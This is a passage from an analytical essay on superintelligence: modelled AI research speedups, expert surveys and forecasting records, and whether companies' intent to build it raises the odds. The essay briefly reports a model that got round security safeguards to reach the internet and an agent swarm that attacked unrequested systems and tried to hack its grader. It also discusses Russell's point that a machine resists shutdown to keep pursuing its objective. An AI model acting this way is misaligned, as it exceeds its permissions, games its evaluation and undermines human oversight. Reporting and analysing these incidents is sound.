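| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 2.9 times | 10.5 | 23 | 111 |

The tenfold figure is therefore only as reliable as the doubling it is based on. At 1.4 times the old pace, researchers would need to be working only about three times as fast.

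Giving more weight to experiments makes the inferred speedup larger, but it also makes any further speedup less useful. Another tenfold increase in labour would multiply research output by about 3.2 if labour and experiments matter equally, and by only about 2.2 if experiments matter twice as much. A speedup of 27 is also hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic's researchers do about a month's work each day. Someone who thinks that experiments are the main constraint has more reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling than to accept a speedup that large.

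### Waiting for experiments

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, which may be false. Suppose a new training method can be tested only in a three-month run on most of a company's chips. A researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast still has to wait three months for the result. If progress requires ten such runs in a row, they will take at least two and a half years, however much labour is added.

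Researchers can save computing power by trying ideas on small models, keeping large runs for the most promising ones, and judging better which experiments to run. Some discoveries also reduce the computing power needed to run AI, so the same chips can support more research. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck applies to the next year.

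If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without training compute growing any faster, which counts against a hard limit at the present speed. The doubling is much weaker evidence about ten times the old pace, when the company would have far more ideas to test on each chip. The details that might settle this are redacted.

### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks the claim rests on inadequately supported assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defenders don't overcome the case for scepticism. In the model above, those defenders need $\lambda$ to be larger than $\beta$ and to stay larger through many doublings, and Good's argument gives no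 reason to expect either.

One year of fast progress wouldn't show that acceleration can sustain itself, because progress may jump to a higher rate when AI first takes over a large share of research, then slow as ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a very rough threshold for self-sustaining acceleration: each extra unit on the ECI must make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic would have met it if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised research productivity by that much. Even a fourfold speedup over the previous two years, very likely an overestimate by the paper's own account, would imply only 9 percent per unit.

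That paper came out before METR's assessment, but Cotra's tenfold figure does not show that the threshold has been reached. If the fourfold gain means 9 percent per unit, the two years cover about sixteen units, and the threshold of 15 percent per unit would have multiplied productivity by about nine. Cotra's tenfold gain is in labour alone. On her own assumption that experiments matter as much as labour, it raises research output only about 3.2-fold, which is short of ninefold. Her estimate, if correct, still shows a very large speedup, and both calculations are too rough to rule out that the threshold is close.

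Thorstad is more convincing about what has been established, but the claim he disputes is much stronger than what a company needs to find a missing method. In the model's slow case, where ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, software still becomes 32 times as efficient in a little over four years. If superintelligence requires one or two new ideas, AI systems might find them even while progress is slowing. Progress could also accelerate for years within today's methods without producing either idea.

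### Whether a missing idea can be checked

METR's figures come from well-specified tasks, and finding a new method may not be one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems "can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." A system that can only answer questions might speed up ordinary research enormously without ever raising the question that would lead to a new method.

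Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and settling conjectures is only part of that. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can find out by trying it. His example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models have used since. Researchers already knew that attention, its central component, could pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field was short of people who would patiently try combinations of known ideas, and AI systems are already very good at that.

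The acceleration may be evidence for Patel's view. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that today's models can't independently run a medium-sized internet business, yet seem to have sped up AI research a great deal. This suggests that AI research is more like mathematics than entrepreneurship. The inference is reasonable but partly circular, because METR measured the speedup with benchmarks made of well-specified tasks. It could have found the same doubling even if the models' progress on everything else had not sped up.

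Patel's argument works best for efficiency, because it is easy to check whether a recipe reaches the same score with half the computing power. To search for a way to learn an accountant's job, somebody has to design a test that a model can pass only by learning the job. Models are still bad at designing tests, as METR's November update found. The test might also be slow, since the trainee takes months to learn the job, although a simulated firm could compress those months into days.

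People could design the test and leave the search to AI, much as they chose the problems that AI systems solved in mathematics. AI is therefore more likely to find a missing method when people can already say what is missing and measure it. They can do this fairly well for learning on the job and for learning from few examples. It is much harder for judgement about which questions to ask, because people would have to wait years for the answers before they could score it. A good test of learning on the job could help sceptics show that current methods fall short, and it would also give the companies' AI systems a target.

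## What experts believe and how well they have predicted

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence on how close AI systems are to improving themselves, so many people ask what experts expect. The experts disagree, and their answers can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. In one survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116.

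### What the surveys asked

Those two dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of them were academics and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's article *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that survey's best-known result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) analysed 4,260 answers from people who had written AI papers.

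The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions every month to the same few hundred experts and to a group of superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its most recent forecast dates for AGI are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Who asked, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
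| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Do you agree that AGI is inevitable? | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, 25% did neither |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
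| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | How likely is it that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if they do, when? | Median expert: 80%, and 2050 |

These questions set very different standards. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform people at everything, including surgery and wiring a house. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately gave no definition, so each person answered about whatever "AGI" meant to them.

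None of the questions in the table is about superintelligence. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked, in a follow-up question, how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions within a given time after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. Combining a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2047 with a 60 percent chance over the next thirty years gives at least a 30 percent chance of something like superintelligence by 2077. This figure is rough because it mixes answers from different people, but the answers suggest that the typical researcher in 2023 thought superintelligence was a serious possibility this century and didn't expect it soon after machines could do every task.

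The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most panellists will eventually agree that AGI exists, a condition people often leave out when they quote the date. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the same expert gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80 percent chance, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

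Two later waves produced no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of harms, made in May and June 2026. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's forecasts of benefits, made in June and July. In both waves the Institute asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, so panellists who disagreed about speed could still answer the same question.

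### How much weight the figures can bear

A difference of opinion about AI doesn't easily explain the gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they don't know why. One possible cause is that they asked about full automation only after asking about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made respondents think of practical obstacles.

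A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The researchers asked half the respondents how likely machines were to reach a milestone within a set number of years, usually ten, twenty and fifty. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, but the first implied an even chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, and the second implied an even chance within 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

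It is also hard to know who the respondents represent. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance. About 15 percent of the people they contacted took part, and they checked for bias and found no sign of a large one. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 answers they analysed were only about 4 percent of the 99,516 invitations. If people who think AGI is inevitable were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a true share of 34 percent would appear as 51 percent.

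The AAAI figure has a different weakness, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76 percent figure is based on about 260 people's answers.

For the AGI question, panellists forecast what other panellists will say, which settles who decides whether a system meets the definition. But a panellist who expects such a system in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The panel's answers are therefore probably a little later than the dates when its members expect the technology itself.

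This approach caused a mistake in the panel's first report. The Institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for "rapid", and the Institute wrongly reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that "rapid" would not be the most common choice. The Institute changed the wording after readers pointed this out.

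All these answers are also old by the standards of the field. Grace and colleagues' respondents answered before developers had trained models to reason step by step. The panel gave its AGI dates four months before the first of the 2026 proofs and six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

Nobody can say how much the forecasts would change in a new survey. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the predicted date for machines doing every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been steadier. The institute asked the same people in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

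A more recent survey covered what AI researchers want rather than what they expect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the AAAI survey, 70 percent had opposed a pause that would last until safety mechanisms were in place. Opinion may have shifted sharply, but slowing down is a milder proposal than a pause, and the two surveys had different respondents.

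### Where prominent researchers stand

Some of the best-known critics of current methods expect superhuman AI anyway. LeCun has long said that machines will eventually surpass people. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks that scaling alone won't be enough. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to an "age of research", but he put a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, five to twenty years away.

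Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but at Davos in January 2026 he still gave it an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that five to twenty years was a reasonable bet for AGI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave the same range for superhuman AI in 2023. These statements all predate the results of late 2026, and Bengio may have changed his view since 2023.

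The firmer sceptics also differ among themselves. At the end of 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing prize-worthy books and converting mathematicians' proofs into computer-checkable form. The bet is unusually useful because they agreed in advance what would count against Marcus. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to unfold over decades. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark of abstract puzzles, argued in 2024 that concentrating on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

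The researcher in that title is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. Voss reports that in January 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034, because progress in practice had been slower than he expected. He made that forecast before most of the year's results, so it may also be out of date. His group is still worried. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, which suggests that the group thinks it could otherwise arrive sooner.

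People inside AI companies tend to expect superintelligence sooner. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the companies were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The statement itself is more cautious and says it is hard to predict how much automating AI research would speed up progress.

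In October, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher in AI safety, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He gave no date, but his estimate implies that he thinks the chance of someone building such AI is at least that high. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The word "may" makes this a weak claim, since someone who gave a 2027 arrival a 5 percent chance could agree with it.

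Prominent researchers therefore tend to give earlier dates than the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, notes that the experts' forecasts fell far short of what leaders of AI companies were warning about. The leaders may know more because they see unreleased models, but they also need investors to believe that something enormous is near. Discounting everyone with a financial interest would exclude people on both sides, since LeCun, a sceptic, has started a company to pursue the alternative he recommends.

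O'Donovan and colleagues suggest a reason to discount some of the confidence on both sides. They cite research on other technologies in which the people closest to the work were less certain than people one step removed. They think the same is true of AI, where a few powerful voices dominate public debate and most researchers hold less dramatic views. Only 3 percent of their respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry. But that question doesn't measure how likely people think superintelligence is, since someone can expect it by 2040 and still worry more about fraud.

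### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters' clearest recent misses are in mathematics. A 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts produced a forecast of 2.3 percent for the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal that AI won in 2025.

A single surprise doesn't show that the superforecasters were bad at forecasting. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave a 2.3 percent chance to each of 38 independent events should expect about one of them to happen. The surprise does favour people who had given higher odds, since someone who had said 20 percent gave the actual result nearly nine times as much probability.

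The review also found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Deep knowledge of a field apparently added little to general forecasting skill. That is a reason not to defer automatically to AI researchers about dates. This three-year comparison doesn't show which group is more accurate over thirty years.

A second forecast concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. Only 63 were computer scientists, and the others included economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks. The panel estimated a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came fourteen months after the survey closed.

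The timing was badly off, although a 60 percent forecast isn't wrong when the event happens. Spread evenly over fifteen years, 60 percent is about a 6 percent chance in any one year. Grace and colleagues' respondents had been further off. They expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics around the middle of the century, about twenty years after it could write a bestselling novel.

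The panel also underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. When the spring 2026 wave opened, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. By Naam's rough estimate, the best models had passed eight hours by September 2026. In an earlier wave, in late 2025, benchmark results had also outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

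### Forecasts that were too fast

Older predictions mostly erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists many of them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. That year I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

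The catalogue leaves out forecasts that came true, so it is a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail. But it shows that brilliant people who knew the technology well have been wrong by decades about when it would match them. Simon and Newell were right about chess except for the date, and Simon's larger prediction has still not come true after sixty years.

Company leaders have made the same mistake on shorter timescales. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. By the end of 2025 AI could outdo most people at many things, but it still couldn't learn an ordinary office job. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That was wrong for the industry as a whole, although he later said it had come true at Anthropic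 and some of its customers.

These records suggest that forecasters have lately underestimated how fast AI would progress on well-specified problems, while enthusiasts have been too early in expecting machines that can fully replace a person. This fits the gap Naam measured between benchmarks and ordinary work. The pattern also arises partly from how forecasts are scored, because tournaments need questions that can be settled within a few years, and those are mostly about tests and benchmarks. Nobody yet has a record of forecasting AGI correctly.

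The panel's error about the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that the experts underestimated how fast verifiable work would improve. How strongly it bears on AGI depends on whether those gains carry over to other work, which the experts already disagreed about. The error therefore doesn't justify moving the panel's date for AGI earlier by the same fourteen years.

### Does disagreement justify agnosticism?

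An expert's forecast can be uncertain in itself, and experts can also disagree with each other. If each expert $i$ gives a spread of possible dates with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of everyone's forecasts pooled together is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pooled}} = \operatorname{average}(\sigma_i^2) + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement among them.

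Suppose each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of twelve years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of twelve years. The pooled forecast then has a standard deviation of about seventeen years. If the experts came to agree on a central date but each stayed as unsure as before, that figure would fall only to twelve, so much of the uncertainty would remain.

A wide spread of dates is still different from agnosticism, because someone who adopts the pooled forecast has a definite credence for every year, such as 40 percent by 2050, and can bet on it. Grace and colleagues produced their pooled forecast by averaging their respondents' curves. As they point out, their large sample makes the average a more precise estimate of what the typical respondent thinks, but it doesn't mean that respondents agree more closely.

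Disagreement supports a *range* of credences when there is no good way to decide how much each group should count. Suppose company insiders give superintelligence a 60 percent chance within ten years and academics give it 5 percent. If $w$ is the weight on the insiders, the combined credence is

$$0.05 + 0.55w$$

Weighting the two groups equally gives about 33 percent. But the insiders see better evidence while also having more reason to exaggerate, and neither group has a track record on questions like this one. Someone who can't rule out any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 for the insiders is left with a range of 16 to 49 percent.

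People often settle on one number when experts disagree, but this is harder to justify for superintelligence because there are no past cases to show which experts predict it well. A patient whose two doctors disagree can average their estimates or choose the doctor with the better record. That works when the doctors have treated thousands of similar cases, because somebody can look up how often each was right. Formal models don't settle the matter either, since the ones that Grace and colleagues list have median dates for AGI or similarly transformative AI that range from 2052 to after the year 3000.

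Some disagreement should count for nothing, though. When the same pool of researchers gives dates sixty-nine years apart for nearly the same event, the gap can't reflect different evidence about AI. Disagreement among people outside the field should also count for little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035. Their disagreement is a reason to be humble about politics, but it is almost no evidence about whether the technology will work, because most of them know about it only from the researchers who already disagree.

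Once the confusions about wording are cleared up, the case for agnosticism differs for each question. Experts disagree much less about whether superintelligence is possible at all. The median panellist gives AGI an 80 percent chance this century, and leading critics of language models expect machines to overtake people eventually. Expert opinion therefore gives the agnostic no reason to lower her 0.95 on this question by much.

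Seventy-six percent of the AAAI's respondents doubted that current methods are enough. That should move her only slightly towards the lower part of her 0.2 to 0.7 range, because they answered by early 2025, when "current AI approaches" meant something narrower.

The experts disagree most about timing. The panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and its chance of superintelligence by then should be lower, unless a company builds one that the panel never gets to judge. Twenty percent is near the middle of the agnostic's original range of 4 to 40 percent for superintelligence within ten years, which covered current methods alone. Employees who think AI research is nearly automated would go well above her 40 percent. She has no strong reason to side with either group. But the panel has underestimated the speed of measurable progress several times in a row, so she should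 be more willing to raise the bottom of her range than to lower the top.

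## Whether the intention to build superintelligence makes it more likely

How hard people try to build superintelligence partly determines when it will arrive, if it ever does. Unlike an asteroid impact, it probably won't happen unless people try to bring it about. Someone who can't say whether superintelligence is feasible may therefore still care a great deal that several rich companies want to build it.

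### Intent, prediction, hope and marketing

*Intent to build* means a developer's actual aim of creating superintelligence, which shows in its plans and spending as well as its statements. It is easy to confuse with the predictions and hopes that a company's leaders express. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed all three in a passage quoted by Soares and Yudkowsky in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", which is a prediction. He added that it was beginning "to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence", which is a statement of intent. He also wrote that "we are here for the glorious future", which is a hope and partly marketing.

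A person can have any one of these without the others. A climber can intend to reach a summit she thinks she probably won't reach. Geoffrey Hinton expects AGI, but he isn't trying to build it.

An intention can also be conditional, and it still counts as an intention as long as the person is acting on it in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

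### Evidence that the aim is real

Safe Superintelligence, the company run by Ilya Sutskever, has the clearest stated aim. It announced in 2024 that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Meta is nearly as explicit. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", and the company named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

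OpenAI still aims to build superintelligence but has started to attach limits to that aim. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Anthropic's aim is harder to establish. Amodei has preferred the phrase "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is close to the lower edge of superintelligence. He admits that his strategy for making the industry safer works best if Anthropic leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he admits to "racing to superintelligence", which overstates this. But Evan Hubinger, who leads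 alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI. This suggests that Anthropic expects someone to build it.

Talk is cheap, so spending is usually better evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky list what companies committed in 2025:

- Microsoft, Amazon and Google each planned to spend $75 billion to $100 billion that year on data centres for AI.
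- OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project.
- Meta expected to spend $65 billion on AI infrastructure, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive to run its superintelligence division.
- Meta also offered as much as $200 million to a single researcher.

Pay was still very high in 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000, and eight- or nine-figure salaries for top engineers at its competitors.

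Most of this spending is weaker evidence of an intention to build superintelligence than it looks, because a company that only wanted to sell chatbots would need the same kind of data centres. Safe Superintelligence's funding is stronger evidence, because the company raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic's use of their own models for AI research is also good evidence. They might be doing this just to improve their products, but a company that wanted AI to build better AI would do it too.

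### The investor theory

Many academics regard all this as a sales pitch. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, a leading AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks even the warnings are part of the pitch, because if a technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate, everyone depends on the company that has it.

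Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, offered Barfield a less cynical explanation. People who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. This would produce leaders who are sincere but overconfident.

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere about the danger but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". When Karpf wrote in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

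The companies have nevertheless delayed some of their plans out of caution. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also put off its share offering for the year while it worked on safety (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These decisions count against the idea that the warnings are purely for show, though six weeks is a short delay. Altman has also made it clear that slowing down does not mean stopping.

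Securities law may provide a better test. The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic for five years. But a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks in a filing that its officers and directors sign, and investors can sue over false statements in it.

But the investor theory concerns motives, and a company can intend to build superintelligence for profit, just as an oil company drills for profit. If Altman wants superintelligence only because it would be extremely profitable, he still wants it. The theory would undermine the case for intent only if the companies took the money and didn't do the work, which is hard to believe given the last few years of research. Even insincere promises can fund a real attempt, because the money they raise pays researchers who do intend to build superintelligence.

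### The argument from the attempt

The agnostic can therefore be fairly confident about intent while she remains unsure about feasibility. The argument that intent matters then goes like this:

- Nobody has ruled out that superintelligence is feasible.
- Capable, well-funded groups are trying to build it.
- Directed effort finds a route more often than chance does.
- Success could be catastrophic.
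- So the attempt deserves attention now.

The first premise gives little support by itself, since nobody has ruled out that some undiscovered tree bark cures ageing, either. The agnostic has stronger grounds, because her range of probabilities for superintelligence within ten years by current methods starts at about 4 percent.

The second premise makes superintelligence more than an idle possibility. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that this comparison works partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. But companies are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

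Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also gives the standard reason for the fourth premise. People can't specify everything they care about, so a very capable machine may pursue an objective that omits something important. His example is a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of people. Yann LeCun has replied that machines won't have destructive drives unless people build them in. Russell answers that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective if it's off.

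A milder version of this has already happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading them. The attacks did little damage, but the premise is only that success *could* be catastrophic, and the incident makes that harder to dismiss.

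The word "now" in the conclusion is justified only if we also assume that preparing takes a long time or that people would get little warning. Russell points out that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

### Russell's driver

Some AI researchers see no need to prepare because they think superintelligent machines will never arrive. In the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) compared them to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver admits that he is heading for a cliff as fast as he can, but asks his passengers to trust that "we'll run out of gas before we get there".

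The comparison is a strong argument against anyone who works on superhuman AI while reassuring people that he will fail. Russell writes in the longer article that people can't insure against catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity". The comparison has much less force against an outside sceptic such as Landgrebe or Smith, who isn't trying to build superhuman AI.

The bus analogy also leaves out the fuel gauge. If the gauge reads empty and the cliff is a hundred miles away, the passengers can reasonably stop worrying about the cliff. For a sceptic about current methods, the gap between AI systems' performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work is something like a gauge, although it is hard to read. But companies that look for new methods are in effect looking for petrol stations, so even an accurate reading wouldn't settle whether they will reach superintelligence.

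Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a version that suits an agnostic better. Someone is driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Häggström thinks the driver should stop the car, and he first likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. He revised that figure to 85 km/h after Amodei offered, as a concrete first step, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

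Amodei rejects this kind of picture because he thinks the builders' choices largely determine how big the risk is. He complains about people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A driver who slows down can use the time to look for the edge, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is a fair reply to the fog metaphor, but it is much harder to reconcile with a wait of 14 days, though he calls that wait a small first step.

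### When effort helps

Effort can find a route to superintelligence only if there is one. Suppose that $q$ is someone's credence that a route exists, and $h$ is the chance that researchers find it in any given year if it does. The chance that they succeed within $n$ years is

$$P = q\,\bigl[1 - (1-h)^n\bigr]$$

More money and more researchers raise $h$ but leave $q$ alone. This table uses an invented $q$ of 0.5 and a period of ten years:

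| Chance per year of finding a route, if one exists | Chance of success within ten years | Credence that a route exists, after ten years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 47% |
| 5% | 20% | 37% |
| 20% | 45% | 10% |

Greater effort makes success more likely and failure more informative. A failed ten-year attempt by a few people shows very little, but if the companies put in a huge effort and still failed, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have today.

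The agnostic should not count the companies' intention twice. Her credence of 0.2 to 0.6 that current methods will produce superintelligence within ten years, if they can produce it at all, already assumes that companies keep trying, as do most experts' predicted dates. Hearing that OpenAI wants to build superintelligence shouldn't change the forecast of anyone who already knew it. She should revise her forecast only if the amount of effort changes, and a delay of a couple of months at one company would make little difference over a decade.

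The history of technology has cases at both extremes. For centuries inventors have tried to build perpetual-motion machines, which would do useful work forever without a source of energy. More inventors would not have helped, because the conservation of energy rules out every such design, so $q$ is effectively zero. Nothing comparable rules out superintelligence. Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues, tried to establish a comparable limit on AI, but neither argument succeeds.

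Alchemists had an achievable goal but the wrong methods. Turning another metal into gold requires changing the nuclei of its atoms, which heating and mixing can't do. Physicists eventually made tiny amounts of gold in nuclear experiments, but their methods came from research on radioactivity by people who weren't trying to make gold, and centuries of alchemy had contributed almost nothing to them. Sceptics who compare today's AI companies to the alchemists have a reasonable worry, because researchers can keep getting better at something that doesn't lead to their goal.

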